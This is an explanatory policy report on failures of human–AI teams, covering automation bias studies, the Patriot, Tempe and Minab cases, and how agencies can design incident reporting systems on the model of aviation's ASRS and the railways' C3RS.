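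Michigan's MiDAS system automatically found people guilty of unemployment benefit fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which people had not worked. The state sent many of its questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking. Some first learned of the accusation when the state seized their wages or tax refunds, after the 30-day deadline for an appeal had passed. A low number of appeals would therefore not have shown that errors were rare. The state later found that even among fraud findings in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong.

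A monthly alarm suits errors that vary by chance, but Robodebt's fault was in the method itself. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member gave a reasoned ruling that averaging was unlawful, and that one ruling should have triggered a review of every case that used it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended publishing significant first-instance rulings, so that claimants, lawyers and journalists could see the pattern even if the agency ignored it.

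## Failures of human–AI teams

A person and an AI system can each perform as expected and still produce a bad decision together. Suppose a vendor sets a benefits tool to flag even slightly suspicious claims, because a caseworker will check them. The agency then gives caseworkers four minutes per file, because the tool passed its tests. The tool meets its specification and the caseworkers meet their targets, but families lose money because the vendor and the agency each relied on the other to be careful.

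The US Army and its contractors had a similar gap in 1991 with the Patriot air defence system. Its computer lost precision when it ran for long periods without a restart. Technical specialists knew this and had written a patch. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, the patch got no priority because the specialists doubted that operators would run the computer for so long. Operators did, and a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

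### Six ways a team can fail

| Failure | What happens | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | A person accepts a wrong output that she could have caught | A caseworker upholds a flag although a letter in the file explains the new address |
| Under-reliance | A person rejects a correct output | After a run of false alarms, she clears a real fraud without reading the file |
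| Mode confusion | A person misunderstands what the system is doing or about to do | She thinks "confirm" saves her notes, but it stops the payment |
| Late or unclear handover | The system passes a task to a person too late or without warning | A flag reaches her ten minutes before the payment run |
| Unclear authority | Nobody is sure who may overrule the system | She thinks only her supervisor can clear a high score, and he assumes she has checked it |
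| Nominal review | A person approves outputs without the time or information to judge them | She has four minutes for a file that takes twelve to read |

Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker with this bias may act on a wrong flag or miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

Under-reliance can begin with a reasonable reaction to mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, reviews evidence that people discount an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Users of a benefits tool that gets one flag in five wrong will see many errors and may lose trust in it.

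Handovers from machine to human are difficult because someone who has been watching for hours needs time to work out what is happening before acting. Breaking Defense attributes deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets to operators who could not switch quickly enough from monitoring to control. An Army general described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic".

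Nominal review is often a budget decision. The benefits agency's 5,000 flags take 333 hours a year to review at four minutes each, and 1,000 hours at twelve. The shorter review saves the agency about a third of a full-time job, but reviewers sign each file without checking it.

### What experiments on automation bias have found

Researchers usually study over-reliance by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and seeing who follows it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults this way in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to view a partly or wholly obscured aircraft.

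After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was right in some rounds and wrong in others. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Participants could then switch their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after getting AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make an agency's staff more likely to follow a bad recommendation.

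That conclusion needs caution. The switching rate counts changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it measures reliance rather than over-reliance. Participants also averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five in the untimed practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Their knowledge of AI was not assigned by the researchers, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the curve.

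The adviser's description mattered too. Participants switched more often for the human than for the AI when they believed the adviser had extensive training, but more often for the AI when they believed the adviser was still in training.

Studies of public servants are more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. No group followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more often when it matched group stereotypes, but the civil servants did not, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary.

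*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined real decisions by staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though all of them had taken 20 hours of training in AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers chose these mistakes themselves, so the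 experiment mainly measured how doctors respond to wrong advice, not how often the model gives it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Dutch experiments tested whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser, while the experiment with doctors tested whether wrong advice makes people's decisions worse. A civil servant who believes every adviser equally would show no automation bias in the Dutch experiments but would still uphold wrong flags. Since the hotline staff caught some errors and the doctors missed some, an agency needs to know what share its own reviewers catch, which it cannot learn from results in another job. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* concludes from earlier research that algorithms' influence on experts is real but "highly contextual".

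Some conditions seem to matter in many settings. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people rely less on wrong recommendations when they have less to keep track of and expect to answer for their decisions. Constant advice may also weaken independent judgement. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who always saw an algorithm's assessment learned to imitate it in the predictions they made before seeing the next assessment. They also often failed to notice when the advice was especially useful. Hiding the fraud score until a caseworker has formed her own view may therefore help less after she has seen a few thousand scores.

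### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Patriot's software followed programmed rules and did not learn from data, but its crews supervised it much as people now supervise AI. The system needed an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it.

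The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it began to descend, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to respond. The system checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and detected none, so the crew fired.

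The RAF inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. Most of the contributing factors were beyond their control:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them.
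- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

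If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Nothing suggests that they knew this.

Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before the system fired. That precaution helped cause the second shootdown. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no missile where the false track was and hit a US Navy F-18 instead.

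The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot for decades, thought the board was showing hindsight bias and the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

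The Army also had earlier warnings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the software could misclassify aircraft, but that developers did not fully fix the problem and crew training never covered it. Hawley had described the general risks of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. In 2004 a senior member of the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

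Even a rare error can make up a large share of a system's actions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. Patriot units shot down two of those flights, or about one in 20,000, but these were two of the 11 times that American units fired (18%). A crew could work with the system for weeks without seeing a mistake and still have good reason to doubt its instruction to fire.

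Investigators agreed that crews should have more control, but this remedy has limits. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training, and Hawley's early recommendations were similar. By 2017, however, he had concluded that people often cannot reasonably be expected to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Ballistic missiles also arrive too fast for a person to handle each step.

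CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) contrasts the Army's "bias towards the system" with the Navy's "bias towards the human" in its Aegis air defence system. An Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, still shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Machine Failing* links the Vincennes and Patriot disasters to flaws in how the military buys and develops software.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and video:

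| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
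| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The software could not predict the woman's path because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it also discarded the record of where she had been. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and they relied on the operator to brake in a real emergency. But the alert came when the car was less than four metres from the woman.

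The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Against company rules, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact.

Uber had also removed two protections. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, because the Uber and Volvo systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which added to the remaining operator's duties and left nobody to notice if she stopped watching.

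Uber's operator had by then completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB noted that people become worse at detecting a system's failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system can make the person monitoring it less attentive. Uber had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the video.

### Why "human error" is a poor code

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with its operators' complacency as contributing factors. A database with space for only one cause would record "operator distracted by phone". The obvious response would be to discipline the operator or remind everyone of the phone rule.

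In the year before the crash, Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained nine. After the crash, it changed both operator oversight and automatic braking. It put a second operator back in each car, installed a camera that sends an alert when the driver looks away, kept Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman without the operator's help.

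In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green argues that the NTSB should not have named the operator as the probable cause of the crash after finding that routine wears down anyone's attention. He thinks even the term "automation complacency" blames the operator's state of mind. He is right that the way the job was set up made inattention likely, but the operator also chose to watch a show on a phone in a moving car. The record should include both facts, since neither "human error" nor "system failure" covers both.

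The code is most harmful when it ends the inquiry. If a supervisor at the benefits agency writes "caseworker failed to spot error", the form is complete and nobody asks whether the screen showed the age of the address data, how many files the caseworker had that day, how long she had for each, or whether her training covered incorrect flags. Any of these factors could lead another caseworker to make the same mistake. CSET looks for automation bias at the level of the user, the technical design and the organisation, and a form could require an entry for each level.

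ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI weapons, goes further, describing brittleness and opacity as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. That is a good reason to examine displays and override controls before buying a system, but some conditions can still be changed afterwards. Uber changed its staffing, monitoring and software within nine months of the crash, and agencies can change a time limit or a screen without waiting for their next contract.

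Classifying an incident as "AI error" can hide the role of people who entered old data, set the pace of work or cut the staff who would have checked the output.

### The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime. Bloomberg's investigation found that at least 123 of the dead were children.

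EconoTimes also relays Bloomberg's finding that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg's sources included officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises the sources as blaming flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Its headline goes further than that account by naming only AI, one of the four factors.

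Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. If Maven correctly displayed an old record that described the site as military, the software worked as designed and the officers who trusted it still made a terrible mistake. Whether the design was adequate would depend partly on whether the screen showed the record's age.

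Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not show whether the person had the time and information to refuse.

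The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not released the results by 26 November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The public account of AI's role therefore rests mainly on press reports with official sources, which are much weaker evidence than the published inquiries into the Tornado and Tempe deaths.

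US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has already tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These checks could catch an outdated record if they use newer or independent sources, but checking against the same old database will probably repeat the error and make officers more confident in it.

Newsweek also reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds or less, but many teams work at the same time, so the average does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school. To decide whether the review was real, the Pentagon's investigators would need to know how long it took, whether the reviewers had a recent image of the site, and what they had to do to reject a recommendation.

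### What a report has to capture

General incident forms often leave out five facts that are particularly important for failures between people and AI. An agency should record them soon after the event, because software updates change screens and people's memories change once they know the outcome. The examples below are for one wrongly stopped payment at the benefits agency.

| Fact | Entry that says too little | Useful entry |
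|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | "Claim flagged" | Score of 87 in red, with no reasons and no date for the address data |
| What else the person could see | "Full case file" | A tenancy letter explained the new address, but it was in another program that takes three minutes to open |
| Time available | "Standard" | Target of four minutes per file, with 31 files still to review that day |
| Power to override | "Yes" | Clearing a flag takes a written reason and a supervisor's approval; upholding it takes one click |
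| How often reviewers agree with the system | "Usually" | The team upheld 97% of flags that month |

The agency should save an image of the screen, or enough data to rebuild it, instead of relying on a description. It should also distinguish what the caseworker could see from information held elsewhere in the agency. The tenancy letter proves that the flag was wrong, but she may not have been able to find that out in four minutes.

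A short statement from the caseworker should cover what she thought the system was doing. A log of the F-18 shootdown, for example, might show an order and a launch, but not that the officer expected the launchers to wait. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend that organisations keep records of changes to permissions, oversight structures and approval pathways. These records would show whether the caseworker actually had the authority to clear the flag that day or had it only according to an old manual.

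The agreement rate needs to be compared with the tool's accuracy. One in five of the benefits tool's flags is wrong, so a perfect reviewer would uphold 80% of them. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors and never clear a correct flag uphold 82%, and reviewers who approve everything uphold 100%. A rate of 97% is a strong sign of nominal review at this agency, although it would be fine for a tool that is wrong only 3% of the time. A rate of 60% would mean reviewers were clearing at least 1,000 correct flags a year.

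If the agency does not know its tool's error rate, it can plant a few known errors among the flags, as Qazi and colleagues did with the doctors, and count how many its reviewers catch. It should tell staff that it does this and remove the planted cases before they affect anyone's payment.

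## Getting staff and contractors to report

Much of the information about an incident has to come from the caseworker, because no log shows what she thought a button did or why she didn't open a letter. She may keep quiet for fear of losing her job. Wei and Heim cite research showing that people fear exposure and reprisal even when a reporting system is anonymous. A 20-minute form also takes time she could spend on five files, and if nothing changed after her last report, she has little reason to write another.

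A legal duty to report does not remove any of these reasons. It usually applies to the agency or its supplier, which can report only what its own people tell it.

A supplier may also decide that silence is safer. Suppose it finds a fault in its model and thinks that reporting it carries a 10% chance of losing the contract. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the agency will find out and end the contract. Silence then halves the risk, even though the agency punishes every breach it discovers. Conscience and reputation matter too, but a severe penalty does little if the agency rarely finds out. The agency can make silence less attractive by getting better at detecting faults or by making it less risky to report them.

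### What hospitals fail to report

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has run two studies of how much harm hospitals' reporting systems miss. Its staff identified cases of harm independently, then checked whether the hospital had recorded each one. Both studies covered patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

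| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Sample | 189 hospitals | 299 harm events among 770 patients |
| Harm events that hospitals captured | 14% | 51% |

All 189 hospitals in the earlier study had a reporting system, but HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that these systems captured only one harm event in seven. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital workers don't report 86% patient harm events* gives the administrators' explanations. Staff had not recognised 61% of the events as reportable, and another 25% were of kinds that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. (Fierce Healthcare describes these as shares of the unreported events, but they add up to 86%, so they are probably shares of all harm events.)

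The newer figures, from Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, are a large improvement. But in 46% of the missed cases, staff still did not consider the event to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*.

Mandatory reporting to state governments did even worse. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* describes an earlier HHS OIG finding that about 12% of harm events met state reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1%. In most of the unreported cases, the hospital's own system had never identified the event, so the hospital was not concealing it. In 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* again found that few of the events hospitals captured reached the federal Medicare agency (CMS) or the states.

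Protection from punishment would therefore not have produced most of the missing reports. Staff also have to know what to report, which is harder with AI. A doctor who deletes a false line from a chatbot's draft may consider it editing rather than a near-miss. An agency can help by giving staff a few examples from their own work and a button that files the draft and the correction together.

Reports also need follow-up. In *Tracking Adverse Events*, Levy (2012) notes that hospitals in the earlier study investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed a policy after five. Not every event calls for a new policy, but a nurse who never hears what happened to her report can't tell whether anyone read it.

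### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976 to fill that gap.

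The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. Because the FAA enforces aviation rules, a pilot who reported a mistake to it would be confessing to the agency that can suspend her licence. NASA has no such power. The FAA has agreed not to ask for information that could identify people in the reports, and NASA has agreed not to provide it, except in cases of crimes and accidents. NASA also bars the system's analysts from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

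FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how a report moves through the system:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. NASA sends any report of a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA, and any report of an accident to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
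3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to an organisation that can deal with it.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It also removes other details that could identify anyone.
5. Reports chosen for full analysis go into a public database in this anonymous form, and NASA destroys the originals.

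After the fourth step, NASA cannot reveal who wrote a report even if someone demands it. But it also can't ask the reporter new questions.

The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone, again except in cases of crimes and accidents. It can still learn of a violation in another way, such as from radar data, and record a finding against the pilot. But it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

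- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace on 1 June and reports it on 5 June. If the FAA detects the violation on radar, it can record a finding but will waive the penalty. If she does it again two years later, a second report will not spare her the penalty, because the first finding is less than five years old. She can file as many reports as she likes, but can normally use the waiver only once in five years.

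The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000, with over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of the 8,846 reports, and mechanics filed only 3%. Incentives and reporting habits differ between jobs, so the low share doesn't show that mechanics make fewer mistakes.

NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to act on them, but some lead to quick repairs. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative said the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

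### The railways' confidential system

The US rail safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, copied the aviation model in its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). NASA receives these reports too, and passes anonymised versions to a review team of managers, workers and the regulator's staff, who look for causes and recommend changes.

Each railway negotiates its own terms. SMART-TD's *Confidential Close Call Reporting System Pilot Program Implementing Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), Norfolk Southern's agreement with two unions and the regulator, gives workers 48 hours to report instead of 10 days. It protects workers from company discipline and the regulator's penalties, and it protects the company from civil enforcement over the same event. Workers get no protection if a manager or inspector saw the event happen. NASA must remove details that would narrow the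 report's possible writers to fewer than three people. If it still can't protect the people involved, it withholds the report from the review team.

The system has attracted far fewer participants than aviation's. Only 23 of nearly 800 US railways had joined by August 2022, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The largest freight railways promised to join after a toxic derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* found two and a half years later that only two had started trials. The companies argued that the system was slow, no better than their own programmes and open to abuse by "repeat offenders".

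The regulator's own analysis found that accidents per million train miles had fallen by about 20% at participating railways, compared with 3% at the others. Railways that volunteer may already be more serious about safety, so the system may not explain the whole difference.

Workers also have to believe that their reports will stay confidential and protect them from discipline. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a trial at three sites of one large freight railway, where workers doubted both, and many reports lacked useful detail. The company had planned a 12-month trial, and it had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. The evaluators concluded that trust grows when workers see that colleagues who report are not disciplined and that their reports lead to improvements. An agency that runs a one-year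 trial might therefore get few reports and wrongly conclude that its staff have nothing to report.

### Two channels and a route for the public

An agency could put CSET's mix of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting into practice like this:

| | Compulsory channel | Protected voluntary channel | Public route |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Harm above a set threshold | Near-misses, hazards and small errors | Anything that seems wrong |
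| Who reports | The agency or its contractor | Individual staff, including contractors' staff | Claimants, patients, relatives and advisers |
| Who receives it | A central office or overseer | A body that cannot discipline staff or award contracts | Any office, which forwards it |
| Protection | None for the organisation, but no retaliation against staff who spoke up | Identity removed, with a limited waiver of discipline | No effect on the person's claim or care |

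The compulsory channel is for events that an organisation would rather not reveal. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the main US database on medical products come from manufacturers that have to submit them. But organisations exploit gaps in reporting laws. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their laws, and companies failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the key. In states that closed the gap, consumers made 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

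Staff or contractors will sometimes report serious events through the voluntary channel. Suppose a caseworker reports that she clicked the wrong button on a confusing screen, and the agency finds that the same screen has stopped payments to 60 families. The agency must still report the harm to its overseer, but that report can describe the screen, the fault and the families' losses without naming her. The FAA similarly leaves all other reporting duties in place when someone files a report with NASA.

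Members of the public usually complain to whoever they dealt with. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. A claimant whose money has stopped will probably phone the benefits office rather than look for a national AI incident website. She has no way of knowing whether AI was involved, so staff who take the call should be able to forward her complaint without asking her to show that it was.

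### Secrecy, public records and prosecution

Aviation's reporting system is hard to copy in classified work. An intelligence analyst can't describe a secret system on a public form, so the office that receives her report needs staff with security clearances and a secure network. It should also be outside her chain of command. An inspector general's office has cleared staff, but it investigates wrongdoing, so the analyst may not see it as neutral. A separate safety centre would be better.

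Removing names protects people less in a small team. If only four analysts use a tool, their manager may easily guess who filed a report about it. The receiving office could wait until it has similar reports from several teams and then describe them together, unless the danger is urgent.

People who report incidents at US agencies also risk having their reports released under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Act has exemptions for classified material, trade secrets and personal privacy, but a caseworker can't be sure how a court would apply them to her report. Congress can exempt a whole category of reports, but a new law must cite the relevant provision of the Act to do so. Complete secrecy would be a mistake, because it would hide patterns of harm from claimants and journalists. Publishing anonymous accounts, as NASA does, would give the public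 most of what it needs to know.

An agency can agree not to discipline a caseworker who reports a mistake, but it usually can't stop a prosecutor from charging her. Soldiers are at greater legal risk because military law can treat negligence as an offence. An officer who reports that he approved a target without opening the image may be admitting to such an offence, even if someone else stopped the strike in time. The department could reduce this risk with a rule that keeps near-miss reports out of disciplinary and criminal cases unless the act was deliberate.

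### The House bill's protection for reporters

*H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the House Armed Services Committee's May draft, would create a process for protected disclosures of AI failures. It covers members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier who report in good faith. The Secretary of Defense would have to ensure that the department does not take adverse contract or personnel action against them, or retaliate in any other way, "on the basis of that report alone".

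Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope. The main difficulty is the word "alone". Suppose a supplier reports that its model mistakes school buses for military trucks, and the department cancels the contract, citing both the report and a late delivery. The department could argue that it did not act on the report alone, and most suppliers have missed a deadline at some point. US whistleblower law gives federal employees a better test. They need only show that a disclosure contributed to the punishment, and the agency must then prove that it would have done the same anyway.

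The draft also protects people from retaliation for reporting a mistake, but not from discipline for making it. An operator who admits that she approved a recommendation without reading it could still be disciplined, whereas the FAA's waiver covers the violation itself. The ban on retaliation seems to apply only to the department, so an engineer fired by her own company would have to rely on other laws. Reports go to the same official who coordinates the response, so a supplier making one is in a position closer to that of someone reporting to the FAA than to NASA.

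Some of this caution is justified. The department must be able to stop using a model that mistakes buses for trucks, and a rule against any adverse action after a report would let a failing supplier protect its contract by reporting a fault. Congress could allow the department to suspend an unsafe system but bar it from using the report to fine the supplier or lower its performance rating. The supplier would still lose money during the suspension, so it would have some incentive not to report. The draft partly addresses this by requiring a way to get timely access to logs and system data, which would help the department find unreported faults.

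### Keeping misconduct outside the protection

Critics of protected reporting worry that it lets people escape punishment they deserve. Vince Verna, a union official, says representatives of the big freight railways call C3RS a "get-out-of-jail-free" programme. He told CBS News that it is really a "don't-shoot-the-messenger program".

Reporting systems usually deal with this worry by excluding crimes and deliberate acts. The Norfolk Southern agreement excludes sabotage, drug and alcohol use, wilful rule-breaking and events caused by the reporter's unauthorised use of an electronic device. Under those terms, the Uber operator in Tempe could not have gained protection by reporting a near-miss that happened while she watched a show on her phone. Workers also can't gain protection by leaving out the worst facts. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive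 Engineers and Conductors* (2026) lets a review team refuse protection if it discovers that a report did not qualify, although the regulator says this is unusual.

These exclusions work well for drunkenness and sabotage but less well for shortcuts. A caseworker who upholds flags without reading the files breaks a rule deliberately, but perhaps because she has four minutes for a job that takes twelve. If the agency excludes every deliberate breach, it will lose the reports that would reveal this problem. It should exclude only people who meant to cause harm, sought personal gain, hid evidence or were unfit for work through drink or drugs. It should protect those who took shortcuts to keep up with their workload.

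Managers need a stricter rule because they set the workload. A manager who reports that her four-minute target is causing errors deserves protection for doing so. But if she keeps the target for another year after learning of the harm, her earlier report should not excuse that decision. No one's protection should stop the families from getting an explanation of what went wrong, even if they never learn the caseworker's name.

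## What an incident record contains and what a database can show

After a caseworker reports that a payment was wrongly stopped, someone has to enter the details in a standard form, and its fields limit what anyone can learn from the record later. If the form has no field for the software version, for example, an analyst can't check two years later whether an update caused the problem. But every extra field takes staff time to fill in, so an agency has to choose its fields carefully.

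### Four templates compared

Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that most jurisdictions have no standard categories or procedures for reporting AI incidents. An agency that wants a reporting form can start from four published templates.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET paper, has a template with nine components. The components come from a review of 12 databases and documents on AI harm, and of reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity.

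*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's list of 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing frameworks. Ten of them appeared in at least three of the frameworks, and the other 19 fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form, mainly for companies that supply high-risk AI systems. Nobody has to use it yet. The EU has adopted the delay that the Commission proposed, so the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that control access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

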